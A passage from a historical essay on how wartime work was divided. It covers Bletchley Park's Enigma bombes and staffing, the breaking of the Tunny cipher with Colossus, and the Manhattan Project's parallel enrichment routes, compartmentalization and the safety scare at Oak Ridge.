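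After choosing a crib, a codebreaker turned it into a *menu*, a diagram showing which letters the crib linked and at which positions. The bombe's operators followed the menu to connect the machine. It was an interface much like Blanch's worksheets, because the operators did not have to understand the German or know why the codebreaker had chosen that phrase.

### The search

A bombe usually had 36 copies of Enigma's wheels. If the menu needed at most 12 of them, the machine could test three wheel orders at once, so 60 orders took 20 runs. In each run, the machine went through all 17,576 positions. No run depended on another, so the work could be divided among up to 20 bombes.

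*The History of Hut 6* has figures that show roughly how long this took. In December 1944 an average of 128 standard bombes completed 204,114 runs, or about one every 28 minutes for each machine, including setup time. At that rate, one bombe would take more than nine hours to try all 60 orders, while 20 bombes would take less than half an hour. The average job took only about ten runs, presumably because the operators could stop when they found the answer and codebreakers could sometimes rule out wheel orders in advance. Other jobs needed extra runs, in case the middle wheel had moved partway through the crib.

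If the crib was wrong, however, all 20 runs would fail. More bombes would show this sooner, but they wouldn't suggest a better crib.

The German navy chose its three wheels from eight, which made the search much longer.

| Search | Wheel orders | Wheel settings to test | Runs, at three orders each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army and air force | 60 | 1,054,560 | 20 |
| Navy | 336 | 5,905,536 | 112 |
| Navy, with the right-hand and middle wheels known | 6 | 105,456 | 2 |

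Hut 8 could often avoid the full naval search by using *Banburismus*, a manual statistical method Turing had invented to identify the right-hand and middle wheels. The method took skilled work, but it saved a great deal of machine time when Bletchley had few bombes. In June 1941 it had only five. Hut 8 stopped using the method in September 1943, when there were enough bombes to replace some of the experts' work as well as the routine work.

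Each bombe needed ten operators to cover 24 hours, so 200 bombes needed more than 2,000 operators. Smith notes that most were members of the Women's Royal Naval Service. The American unit had four shifts of 30 men for its ten bombes, or 12 men per machine, including supervisors, an engineer and technicians. On each shift one man operated a bombe and another checked its results. They had to set up the machine exactly as the menu required, because a bad connection could make a good crib fail.

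When a bombe had found the right settings, typists decoded the day's messages on British cipher machines set up to work like Enigma. The decoded messages went back to the watch, whose members searched them for future cribs, and then on to Hut 3. Each day's results thus helped the codebreakers make their next guesses, and a long interruption could leave them short of fresh cribs just when they needed them most.

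By the end of the war, Hut 3 had more than 550 people. Its translators had to understand military German, and its analysts had to fit many messages together, because one message rarely meant much by itself. The staff also had to disguise the intelligence they sent out so that the Germans wouldn't guess its source.

### The shortage of clerks

In October 1941 Turing, Welchman and two colleagues, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry, bypassed Alastair Denniston, the head of Bletchley Park, and wrote directly to Winston Churchill. They asked for more clerks and typists rather than more mathematicians. A shortage of clerks had stopped the punched-card section's night shift, which delayed finding the naval settings by at least twelve hours a day. They said about twenty untrained women would be enough to restart the shift. Hut 6 also couldn't decode some messages from the Middle East because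 it was short of about twenty trained typists. In a note headed "Action this day", Churchill told his staff to give the codebreakers everything they wanted.

This is good evidence that routine labor was limiting Bletchley's output at the time. A few dozen clerks and typists would have sped up the work of some of the country's best codebreakers by half a day. The writers may have noticed other sections' shortages more readily than their own, but a later internal review by Nigel de Grey, Bletchley's deputy head, supports them. Grey and Sturdy report that the review found the supply of codebreakers generally adequate. The hardest people to find were bombe mechanics, skilled radio operators and supervisors for the clerks. Bletchley was therefore also short of people with practical skills, whom it couldn't replace with typists.

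Machines were scarce too. Bletchley had 15 bombes in November 1941, and its sections competed for them. By the end of the war there were about 200 in Britain and 125 run by the US Navy in Washington. The extra machines let codebreakers try doubtful cribs and work on less urgent keys, which they had often had to give up before. Hut 6 recorded 79 breaks in one month of 1941 and 945 in one month of 1944. The Germans were also using more keys by then, so the extra bombes explain only part of the increase.

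### How far to divide the work

Denniston and Knox disagreed about whether a scholar's work could be split into stages. In 1941 Knox protested against a plan for him to solve ciphers and leave the results to others. He argued that a scholar had to follow his research from the raw material to the final text. Denniston replied that the designer of a Rolls-Royce didn't have to drive it to the customer, and that others could exploit Knox's results while he went on to new problems.

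Denniston was right that one scholar couldn't decode and translate everything that a single solution made readable. But Knox also had a point, since codebreakers often worked out how to break the next messages by reading the last ones. He broke the Enigmas of the Italian navy and the German secret service, so his way of working could produce results, but it would have been much harder to run Hut 6 that way.

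Hut 6 was slow to separate skilled from unskilled work. The Americans who joined it in 1943 had expected a few experts supported by many clerks, but found that Hut 6 tried to hire very intelligent people for almost every job. Codebreakers drew their own menus until a few months before the war in Europe ended, when full-time menu-makers took over part of the task. The Americans attributed this partly to a lack of machines and suitable staff, and partly to a belief that codebreakers should stay familiar with the routine work.

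They thought the policy wasted talent and made people more dissatisfied with dull work than they needed to be. But it also gave Hut 6 capable people to call on in an emergency. The case for keeping codebreakers close to routine work seems strongest for reading old messages, where they might notice a new crib, and weaker for drawing menus. Nobody seems to have measured how many breaks the policy produced.

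Historians have often compared Bletchley to a factory. Smith quotes Jon Agar's description of the Bletchley of 1944 as "an industrialized enterprise", with a fine division of labor, a very large staff and machines at the bottlenecks. This description fits the cipher-machine typists well. Their managers recorded the output of each shift, machine and "girl", and moved staff to match. From 1943 the bombe stations also sent in daily records of delays. *The History of Hut 6* credits these records, along with better communication between sections, with moving jobs through the machines faster.

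Christopher Grey's *Decoding Organization* describes Bletchley as more unevenly organized. It reproduces a 1943 memorandum in which Nigel de Grey joked that anyone who proposed Bletchley's actual structure would be sent to an asylum to rest. Staff from the army, navy, air force and civil service worked side by side but answered to different authorities. In Hut 6, a major might work under a lieutenant or a younger civilian who was better at the job. According to Hut 3's own history, people who did their work well were mostly left to do it their own way.

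Grey also finds that Bletchley became much more like a factory between 1940 and 1942, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Agar's description fits the work of the bombe rooms and the typists, where managers could count what each person produced. It fits the watches and Hut 3 less well, because nobody could say in advance how long it should take to find a good crib or understand a puzzling message.

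Secrecy divided the staff further. Under a security rule called *compartmentalization*, Bletchley told each worker only what the job required. One codebreaker recalled having no idea what anyone outside her small group was doing. According to Grey and Sturdy, an engineer who serviced machines for another cipher assumed that the rest of Bletchley was a cover for his section, when most of it was working on Enigma.

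The rule hurt morale. Radio operators at the Sandridge station wrote to their union's journal asking to see a few decoded messages, or at least to learn more about their work. In January 1944 Sandridge had a success rate of 35 percent on international radio links, while four other stations managed 49 to 64 percent. Secrecy may not explain the gap, since some stations' signals may have been harder to intercept than others'. Bletchley did tell its bombe operators a little about the value of their work to encourage them. It also shared information more freely where codebreakers needed it. The watches saw the decoded messages, and from 1943 their officers met the research staff every day.

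### When the leaders moved on

Alexander, a chess master who had joined Hut 8 in 1941, gradually took over from Turing as its head. Turing was running out of theoretical problems on naval Enigma by the end of that year, and he spent part of 1942 on Tunny, a different German cipher whose machine Bill Tutte had reconstructed. He left for the United States in November 1942 and never worked in Hut 8 again. By the autumn of 1944 the hut no longer needed a mathematician as its head, and Patrick Mahon, who had studied French and German at Cambridge, succeeded Alexander.

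Hut 8's worst period began before Turing left for America. Early in 1942 the U-boats in the Atlantic added a fourth wheel to their machines, which multiplied the number of starting positions by 26, and Hut 8 couldn't read their messages for most of the year. It began reading them again in December, a month after Turing's departure, with the help of codebooks that British sailors had taken from a sinking U-boat. We can't judge from this how much difference Turing's full attention would have made, because the hut lacked both documents and suitable bombes for much of the year.

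Hut 6 also changed leaders when Milner-Barry succeeded Welchman in 1943. The hut was then making around 400 breaks a month, and that figure more than doubled the next year. The number of standard bombes in use also roughly doubled between late 1943 and the end of 1944, so the increase is weak evidence of which man was the better manager, but it does show that Hut 6 could keep growing without the person who had planned it.

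These handovers all came after Turing and Welchman had found the main methods and set up the huts, so they are weaker evidence about the early years, when, in Alexander's view, Turing came closer than anyone to being indispensable to Hut 8. Independent discoveries give a little evidence about that period. The Poles, Knox and Welchman each thought of finding army and air force settings by stacking sheets or films marked with possible positions, so several good codebreakers could evidently come up with that idea. Nobody else is known to have worked out the naval system that Turing solved in 1939. But Alexander wrote that Turing was the only codebreaker who thought the problem worth tackling at first, so perhaps nobody else had tried.

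## Breaking the Tunny cipher at Bletchley Park

*Tunny* was Bletchley's name for a cipher machine that the German army began using in June 1941 for messages between its headquarters. The Poles had given Bletchley the wiring of Enigma's wheels, but the codebreakers had no such help with Tunny. They had never seen the machine and worked out its design from the messages it produced. Later they found a way to search for its settings two wheels at a time, which let a large staff with new machines share the job. Three of the codebreakers described the work in a 1945 internal report, later published as *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (Good, Michie and Timms, 2015).

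### One message sent twice

Tunny enciphered teleprinter text, in which each letter is a group of five symbols, each a dot or a cross. The machine generated a long stream of letters, the *key*, and added it to the message symbol by symbol. Two matching symbols add up to a dot, and two different ones to a cross. Adding the same key again restores the message, so the receiving machine only had to generate the same key.

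This kind of cipher fails if an operator uses the same key for two messages. Adding the two ciphertexts together cancels the key and leaves the sum of the two original texts. A codebreaker can then guess a word in one of them and see whether the guess produces sensible German in the other.

On 30 August 1941 a German operator sent two very long messages with the same *indicator*, the twelve letters the receiver used to set the wheels. They were the same message, typed twice by hand with different spacing, misspellings and corrections. These differences put the two copies out of alignment, by more than 100 letters at the end, so the text a codebreaker had already read in one copy helped to predict the next letters of the other. Identical copies would have been useless, because their sum would have been all dots. Colonel John Tiltman read both messages and recovered 3,976 letters of key.

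### The repeat at 41

The Research Section, a small group at Bletchley, spent the rest of 1941 trying to work out what kind of machine could have produced this key. If each letter is written as a column of five symbols, the key forms five long rows. According to Good and colleagues, the section concentrated on the wrong idea, that each row was the sum of two or more short, regularly repeating patterns. Its only progress came from the twelve-letter indicators. Most of the letters could take 25 values, but the last could take only 23 in any month, which suggested a wheel with 23 positions.

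After about three months, the head of the section, Major Gerry Morgan, gave Bill Tutte a copy of the key. The Times' *Bill Tutte* describes him as a young chemistry graduate student with no formal training in mathematics. In *At Bletchley Park*, Tutte (2000) supposed that Bletchley had picked him for his reputation at Cambridge as a puzzle solver.

At a training school in London, Tutte had learned to write a cipher text in rows of a fixed length and look for patterns that recurred from one row to the next. He recalls in *FISH and I* that he could not decide between lengths of 23 and 25, so he tried both at once by using 23 × 25 = 575. He had little faith in this but "thought it best to seem busy". He found few repeats straight down the page but many along a diagonal, which meant they would line up vertically at a length of 574. They did, and they lined up even better at 41, which divides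 574.

The top row of the key contained the pattern of a wheel with 41 positions that moved one step for every letter. When Tutte removed that pattern, the remainder came from a wheel with 43 positions that sometimes moved and sometimes stood still, which is why a search for regular patterns alone had failed. Bletchley called the regular wheels *chi* wheels and the irregular ones *psi* wheels.

The whole section then joined in. Its members split each of the other four rows into a chi wheel and a psi wheel, and found that the chi wheels had 31, 29, 26 and 23 positions. They still had to explain why the psi wheels stopped and started. Each row gave a partial record of when its psi wheel had moved, and the five records fitted together, so all five psi wheels must have moved and stopped together. The combined record almost repeated every 37 steps, which led the section to two more wheels, of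 37 and 61 positions, that controlled when the psi wheels moved. Tutte said it was an exaggeration to credit him with the whole reconstruction, as some accounts do.

The work on the other four rows could be divided up, but only because Tutte had shown what to look for in them. He may not have been far ahead of his colleagues. He says that if he had missed the diagonal, he would have tried the other rows in turn, and the fifth would have worked at once because 575 is a multiple of 23. Anyone else who suspected a wheel of 23 positions could have done the same, but nobody had in the months the section had been working on the key.

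A few weeks later the section failed at a similar problem, even though it now knew how the machine worked. In March 1942 three messages sent on one key gave it about 1,000 letters of very reliable key. It put all its effort into finding the wheels' new patterns from this key, but the Germans had improved the psi patterns, so the January method no longer worked. The section recovered that month's patterns from a different pair of messages with nearly identical indicators. In July Alan Turing found a method that worked on an ordinary stretch of key, though Tutte admitted that he never used it successfully himself.

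So the person who got furthest changed from one problem to the next. Timing mattered too. Good and colleagues thought Bletchley would probably never have broken Tunny if the Germans had used the better patterns from the start.

### Two wheels at a time

In July 1942 Major Ralph Tester set up a section to read Tunny messages as they came in, and until October it read nearly all of them. Then the Germans replaced the indicators with a number that referred to a book of settings. Tester's staff could still read messages that operators had carelessly sent on the same key, and work out the wheel patterns from them. For any other message they also needed the starting positions of the twelve wheels, which had about 16 billion billion possible combinations.

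That November Tutte found a way to deal with two wheels while ignoring the other ten. He used an idea from Turing's method and looked at whether each symbol changed from one letter to the next, rather than at the symbol itself.

The top two rows of a message *match* at a given step if both change or neither does. Two random rows would match half the time. The psi wheels' top two rows matched about 70 percent of the time, because neither changed when the wheels stood still and both usually changed when the wheels moved. In a sample of messages, the top two rows of the German text matched about 63 percent of the time, mostly because operators typed punctuation signs several times in a row, and repeating a character changes none of the rows.

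When the machine added the psi wheels to the text, the sum matched wherever both of them matched or neither did, which happened in

0.70 × 0.63 + 0.30 × 0.37 ≈ 0.55

of the steps. The chi wheels then hid this small surplus. A codebreaker who subtracted the first two chi wheels at their correct positions would see it again, while at wrong positions the rows would match only about half the time. There are 41 × 31 = 1,271 pairs of positions to try, and the correct pair should give the most matches.

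In a message of 4,000 letters, the correct pair gives about 2,200 matches and a wrong pair about 2,000. The best of the 1,270 wrong pairs will reach about 2,100 by chance, so the correct pair still stands out. In a message of 1,000 letters, the correct pair gives about 550 matches, and so does the best wrong pair. The test therefore needed long messages. Good and colleagues put the minimum between roughly 1,200 and 6,200 letters, depending on the wheel patterns.

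Testing all five chi wheels together would have meant trying 41 × 31 × 29 × 26 × 23 = 22,041,682 settings. Setting two wheels first and then each of the others separately reduced this to 1,271 + 29 + 26 + 23 = 1,349. Simon's silent safe and his safe with clicking dials differ in the same way, because a click confirms each dial separately. The Tunny staff also used the word "click" for a coincidence that confirmed a theory.

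Nobody could have divided the work this way without knowing about a weakness in the cipher. The Germans had balanced each row of the psi key so that it changed half the time, which made any single row seem hopeless to attack. But they had made all five psi wheels stop together. If each wheel had stopped independently, the changes in any two rows would have matched only half the time, and Tutte's test would not have worked.

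The Research Section had tried a statistical method once before, early in 1942, when it failed to set a pair of wheels using the surplus of dots in one row of ordinary German text. There is no record of anyone else finding the two-wheel test, but someone else might have found it by the spring, since Turing's idea was only four months old when Tutte used it and the indicators had been gone for only a few weeks.

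### Colossus

The Research Section first tried the test by hand and set all five chi wheels of a message of about 4,000 letters. Working by hand was much too slow for daily use. Tutte explained the method to Morgan and to the mathematician Max Newman, who proposed doing the counting electronically. In December 1942 Newman got the job of developing machines to do this.

Newman's first machine, *Heath Robinson*, began work in June 1943. It ran two loops of punched paper tape side by side, one carrying the message and the other the wheel patterns, and counted the matches. For three months the section never set more than three messages in a week, and Tester's staff regarded it with some amusement. A tape usually held about 3,000 letters, and leaving out a single letter ruined the run. An error that slipped through several stages could take days to trace. Newman's staff eventually made every tape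 twice and compared the copies, and checks of all kinds took up about half their operating time.

Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer who had designed part of Heath Robinson, had the idea for its successor, *Colossus*. It held the wheel patterns in electronic valves, so it needed only the message tape, which it read at 5,000 letters a second. It could also test five settings at once. Altogether it was about 12.5 times as fast as Heath Robinson. The first Colossus arrived in February 1944 and immediately more than doubled the section's output. By the end of the war there were ten.

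Colossus could read a 4,000-letter message in 0.8 seconds, so it could test all 1,271 settings of the first two chi wheels in under four minutes, not counting setup time. Testing all 22 million settings of the five chi wheels would have taken about 41 days. In one week of March 1945, Newman's section set the chi wheels of 358 messages. Doing that by brute force, with messages of the same length, would have required about 2,000 Colossi running day and night. The search would have been easy to divide among that many machines, but Britain could not have built them. Flowers's machine made the search 12.5 times as fast, while Tutte's test shortened it by a factor of about 16,000. At least in this case, discovering where to divide the problem helped more than any increase in staff or machines that Bletchley could have hoped for.

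Good and colleagues give figures for the growth of Newman's section. Members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens, ran its machines and did most of the clerical work.

| Date | Codebreakers | Engineers | Wrens | All staff | Messages with chi wheels set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 18 | 2 (April to June) |
| September 1943 | 5 | 7 | 16 | 28 | 17 (July to September) |
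| April 1944 | 6 | 18 | 68 | 93 | 1,446 (April to June) |
| September 1944 | 20 | 23 | 180 | 225 | 1,638 (July to September) |
| April 1945 | 22 | 28 | 273 | 325 | 4,332 (January to 8 May) |

Output followed staff size only loosely. Between September 1943 and April 1944 the staff roughly tripled, while quarterly output rose 85-fold, partly because the section received 15 times as many tapes and partly because it set 35 percent of them, up from 6 percent. Over the next five months the staff more than doubled, but output rose only 13 percent. The Germans had started changing all the wheel patterns every day that summer, so the new staff spent much of their time recovering patterns. The two sections recovered 80 sets of patterns between July and September, up from 19 in the previous quarter.

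### The handover

After setting the chi wheels, Newman's section subtracted their key from the message and printed the result, which Bletchley called a *de-chi*. This was the German text with the psi wheels' key still added to it. Tester's section did the rest by hand from the printout, using its knowledge of German.

A full stop in German teleprinter text usually took four characters. If the psi wheels stood still there, the machine added the same letter to all four, and experienced codebreakers recognized the resulting groups by sight. JNKH, for example, was a full stop with TTTT added. The codebreakers could then guess the words on either side, recover more of the psi key and work out how the wheels were set.

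The de-chi was therefore the point where the statistical work ended and the linguistic work began. The codebreakers took a while to settle on this division. After setting the chi wheels of the first message, the Research Section argued about whether to find the psi wheels by statistics or by guessing the text. Newman originally planned for machines to set all twelve wheels, and for some months they did. Then his section realized that Tester's staff could finish the job by hand from a de-chi.

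The best place to divide the work depended on how the Germans enciphered their messages and how many machines Bletchley had. In December 1943 the Germans began making the psi wheels' movement depend partly on the text of the message. The machines of the time couldn't handle this, so the division became unavoidable. Reusing a setting also no longer produced the same key twice, so Tester's section lost its main source of readable messages and had to rely on Newman's. The division changed again when Colossi became more plentiful, and in 1945 machines set all twelve wheels for 1,040 of the 4,332 messages.

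By then the two sections were part of a long production line. About 600 people at Knockholt, a listening station, recorded the signals and punched the tapes. Newman's section had 67 Wrens and 7 codebreakers on each shift. Tester's section found the remaining settings, and its typists decoded the messages on copies of the Tunny machine. From January 1944 a joint registry kept track of every tape, and few went missing.

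Newman organized his codebreakers and his Wrens differently. The codebreakers changed jobs every week or so and took turns doing research. Good and colleagues report that the codebreakers got most of their important ideas from routine work, then developed them during their research weeks. This supports Hut 6's policy of keeping its experts close to the daily work, although the writers were judging a system they had worked in.

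The Wrens trained for up to two weeks and then worked in fixed jobs. As the section grew, they found it harder to see how their jobs fitted into the whole, and the research logs were too mathematical for them to read. Several still showed a talent for codebreaking. In January 1945 a committee of 4 men and 14 Wrens started organizing lectures and seminars on the theory, which the staff attended in their own time.

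## The Manhattan Project across its sites

When the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American program that made the first atomic bombs, didn't know which of several methods would succeed, they built full-size factories for more than one. Britain could not have built 2,000 Colossi to make up for the lack of one good idea, but the Manhattan Project had enough money and labor to work on something like that scale.

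### The size of the project

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used figures from the project's postwar personnel report. The project's contractors had 125,310 employees at the peak in June 1944. By the end of 1946 they had made about 610,000 hires, because so many workers left and had to be replaced. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project up to August 1945, though this counts people more than once if they left and were rehired.

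Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which produced enriched uranium, and at Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand employees at most, or under 2 percent of the project's peak workforce. Other scientists worked at universities and in the plants, so the total share working in research was higher. But even if research employed five times as many people as Los Alamos, that would have been only about 8 percent.

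Monthly spending rose from $2 million in January 1943 to $111 million in August 1944. The total by the end of 1946 was $2.19 billion.

This growth was far faster than the 30 percent a year that Vyssotsky thought a large software project could sustain, and it happened even though workers were constantly leaving. Turnover among construction workers averaged 17 percent a month at Oak Ridge and 20 percent at Hanford, so Hanford's builders had to hire the equivalent of their entire workforce every five months. They could do this only because most newcomers needed little training and didn't need to understand the project. Turnover among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants was much lower, at 6.6 percent a month.

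### Groves as coordinator

In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, asked a committee of scientists three times for a report on nuclear fission. Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, writes that the first two reports recommended more research. For the third, Bush added chemists and engineers to the committee and asked only whether it was possible to build a bomb. The committee replied that, with enough effort, the project would almost certainly succeed within several years, and that it would cost $133 million.

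Bush set up research centers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley, and began handing the project to the Army. Colonel James Marshall took charge in June 1942, but Bush thought he was moving too slowly. In September the Army replaced him with Leslie Groves, who had run its construction program and soon became a general. By December Groves had committed the project to spending more than $500 million. He had also decided to create a separate laboratory to design the bomb and chosen the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct it, over the objections of the other laboratory directors.

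The work sped up soon after Groves succeeded Marshall, which is some of the better evidence from the project about the effect of replacing a leader. But Groves also had more power than Marshall. According to *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995), Groves spent part of his first day asking the official who controlled war materials for the highest priority rating. When the official laughed, Groves said he would have to tell the president that they disagreed about the most important project of the war, and he got the rating. Marshall might have moved faster with the same rating, and planners had picked out the Oak Ridge site before Groves arrived.

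Many of the scientists saw Groves as a bureaucrat who got in their way. In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), Goldberg defends him, arguing that he understood the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. Isenstein credits Groves with dividing the job into manageable pieces and putting them back together. Groves did integrate the work in that sense, but he relied on scientists for technical judgments, and two of them, James Conant and Richard Tolman, were his official advisers.

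In October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an answer like "within 25 or 50 percent", but they told him they knew it to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. The size of the factories depended on that amount, and he had to start building them before anyone knew it precisely.

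In July 1943 Oppenheimer told Groves that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimates had suggested. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, recounts that Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, immediately lobbied for more of the equipment his laboratory had developed. Groves eventually agreed to double the part of Oak Ridge that used it. Given a single number about the bomb, engineers in Tennessee could plan a factory without knowing how the bomb worked, but they couldn't tell whether the number was accurate.

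### Several routes at once

The project could make a bomb from uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, was fairly well understood but very hard to separate from ordinary uranium. Plutonium was easier to separate from the uranium in which it formed, but almost nothing was known about it. Groves pursued both and paid for more than one method of separating uranium. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) treats this as the classic case of *parallel routes*, in which a project pursues several approaches to one goal because nobody knows which will work.

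In the spring of 1942, Conant told Bush that five methods of separating uranium looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays might make some six months or a year slower than others. He wrote that anyone who dropped some of the methods at that point "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

Suppose that each method is equally likely to take 24, 30 or 36 months, and that a delay in one does not make a delay in another more or less likely. The average time until the first success then falls as the project pursues more methods.

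| Methods pursued | Average months to first success | Months saved by the last method added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | |
| 2 | 27.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 26.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 25.3 | 0.7 |

Each extra method saves about half as much time as the one before. Lenfle reports that in the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, similarly found that the value of additional attempts in military research falls quickly beyond three or four.

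The example is too optimistic if one problem can delay every method. This happened in July 1943, when Oppenheimer warned that the amount of uranium needed had tripled, which meant every separation method would take longer to reach the goal. Plutonium gave better protection against a setback with uranium because producing it raised different difficulties.

Groves saved more time by overlapping the usual steps of finishing the research, building a small pilot plant, learning from it and then designing the factory. At Hanford, DuPont designed and built the full-size plant while scientists were still doing the research and other engineers were building and running a pilot plant at Oak Ridge. In Amdahl's terms, the overlap shortened the sequential part of the job, which adding workers could not have done. It was also risky, because a bad research result could have made an expensive building useless.

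### How rivals became stages

By the spring of 1944 the project was in trouble. Neither of its two chosen methods was enriching uranium enough, and Los Alamos was about to learn that plutonium would not work in its preferred bomb design.

The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing a third method, thermal diffusion, for the Navy. The Manhattan Project's leaders had rejected it at the start as less promising. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that a thermal diffusion plant could enrich the uranium slightly, and the other plants could then enrich it further.

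Groves sent a committee to look at Abelson's work and then gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. The new plant began production in early 1945. Meanwhile another committee looked for the best way to combine the three rival methods, and by February it had settled on an order in which each plant would feed the next.

Lenfle explains that the three enrichment methods could be combined because they all produced the same thing, uranium with a higher share of uranium-235. One plant could use another's output without either changing how it worked. Combining uranium with plutonium would have been much harder, since they came from entirely different processes, so Groves had to keep paying for both.

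Nobody working on a single method was in a good position to see this. Columbia and Berkeley had each developed one of the project's two main uranium methods, and Abelson worked outside the project. Researchers at each laboratory naturally asked how their own method could do the whole job. Lawrence, for example, responded to the shortage in 1943 by asking for more of his own equipment. Oppenheimer needed the uranium and had no method of his own to promote. Lenfle counts him and Groves among the few people with a view of the entire project.

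But that view wasn't enough by itself. The leaders had known about thermal diffusion from the beginning and had spent about two years treating the methods as competitors. They may have needed to see how the leading methods fell short before a method that could do only the first part of the job looked useful.

Lenfle thinks the combination very probably saved the uranium bomb, and the timing makes this plausible. According to Goldberg, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 used all the uranium-235 the project had separated, and there would not have been enough for another until January 1946. If the plants had been much less productive, the first bomb would also have come later.

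It is harder to say how many of these routes were worth their cost. The project spent more than fifteen times the committee's estimate of $133 million, and its priority rating put it ahead of munitions, rubber and aviation fuel. In October 1942 Groves said that, given a choice between a good method and a promising one, the project should build both. Lenfle argues that this wealth doesn't limit his findings, because it let managers try a wide range of strategies. He seems right about whether rival methods can be combined, but a manager with a fixed budget can't learn from his findings which ones to drop, because Groves could usually avoid that decision. With only $133 million, Groves would have had to choose in 1942, when the evidence was poor.

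Project managers have not generally followed Groves's example. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes Lenfle and a co-author, who recall that experienced managers reacted with distaste to the project's real history because it broke the rule of finishing and reviewing one phase before starting the next. The rule makes sense when a delay does less harm than building a useless factory. Groves's superiors judged that a delay would be worse, because they believed Germany might get the bomb first.

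### What each site knew

Bletchley Park kept its sections from knowing about each other's work, and Groves applied the same compartmentalization across a continent. Scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley were supposed to know only about their own part of the project. Most production workers didn't know what they were producing. The Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* records that when Bill Wilcox, who went to work at Oak Ridge, asked in his job interview what he would be doing, he was told only that it was secret.

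Groves gave two reasons for limiting what people knew to their own jobs. A spy or a careless talker could reveal only a small part of the project, and people would concentrate on their own work. The turnover figures give both arguments some support. Hundreds of thousands of people left the project, and it was safer if they knew little about it. Their replacements could also start sooner if they had less to learn.

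The rule also reduced the amount of coordination. Six main sites, counting the three university centers, Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos, make 15 pairs, but only six links are needed if each site deals only with Groves's office. Someone in that office must then notice when people at one site know something that those at another need, because both groups may know too little to ask.

Many scientists thought that this would waste effort and slow them down. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that before Los Alamos was ready, his group leader at Princeton sent him to Chicago to visit each research group and learn about its problems. One group had been working on a problem for three months when Feynman suggested another method, and they solved it in half an hour. This is a single story, and Feynman is describing his own success. But it does show that a visitor could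 sometimes help with little effort, and the visit was possible only because the barriers between laboratories were incomplete.

The complaint about duplicated work is harder to assess because some duplication was deliberate. Groves paid several groups to pursue the same goal by different methods, which provided insurance if one method failed. Groups that unknowingly repeated each other's experiments provided no such insurance, but the two kinds of duplication would have been hard to tell apart in the accounts. The project also had enough money to absorb waste that would have stopped a poorer one.

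Edward Condon objected to the security rules so strongly that he resigned. He had directed a large research laboratory at Westinghouse, and Oppenheimer had chosen him as his deputy at Los Alamos. Seidel explains in *Here's your damned organization chart* that Condon thought the rules would keep Los Alamos from working effectively with the other sites. In his resignation of 26 April 1943, Condon told Oppenheimer that the policy left him doing "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back".

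Oppenheimer never managed to replace Condon. Scientists with little experience of administration took over much of the work. According to the laboratory's administrator David Hawkins, this made it more united but less efficient. Los Alamos succeeded without Condon, which shows that he was not indispensable, but not that he was wrong about the compartmentalization rule. Oppenheimer soon began allowing open discussion inside the laboratory, though Groves forbade the staff to discuss other sites' work there.

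### The danger at Oak Ridge

The most serious known failure of the rule involved safety. Feynman recalls that the staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in their samples, despite instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go and see what they were doing. The Army refused at first because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's knowledge in one place.

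When Segrè finally got there, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution through the plant. He asked whether they planned to handle the enriched material the same way, and they said they did. He then asked whether it would explode, a possibility they had not considered.

The Army had considered the danger. Its officers knew roughly how much material a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much, so they assumed it was safe. The physicists at Los Alamos knew that a far smaller amount could start a deadly reaction under conditions that were common in the plant, but they didn't know how the plant stored its material. The instructions about measuring samples didn't give either group the information it was missing.

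Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole Oak Ridge plant and note where material would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely be in one place. Feynman, who led one of the groups, then went to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room, but not the boxes in the room on the other side of the wall. The safe amount in each room depended on what was in the other, so someone responsible for only one room could have followed a sensible limit and still been in danger.

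The remedy was fairly simple and included spacing the boxes farther apart. Before a meeting with the plant's managers, a lieutenant told Feynman that the colonel wanted him to give them the safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them. Oppenheimer had told him to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety if the right technical people were missing from the meeting. Feynman used the same warning to oppose the colonel's order, saying that Los Alamos would accept responsibility only if the plant's staff were fully informed. They listened to him, according to the chemistry blog Chemjobber (2013).

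Feynman believed that the plant would have blown up if nobody had looked into the problem. He made that judgment years later, and his impatience with military secrecy may have influenced it. Still, the Army made a mistake, regardless of how bad an accident would have been.

Blanch's computers could produce correct tables by following rules they did not understand because she had worked out every step in advance and built in checks for mistakes. But nobody at Los Alamos could foresee every way the Oak Ridge staff might move a tank or stack a box, so somebody at the plant had to be able to recognize a new danger. That didn't require explaining chain reactions to tens of thousands of workers. Oppenheimer had given Feynman a short list of technically capable people at Oak Ridge and told him to make sure they attended the meeting and really understood.

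## Los Alamos and the implosion bomb

Oppenheimer could send Feynman to explain the danger at Oak Ridge because the scientists at Los Alamos knew roughly what their whole laboratory was doing. Groves had exempted Los Alamos from most of the internal secrecy he imposed elsewhere.

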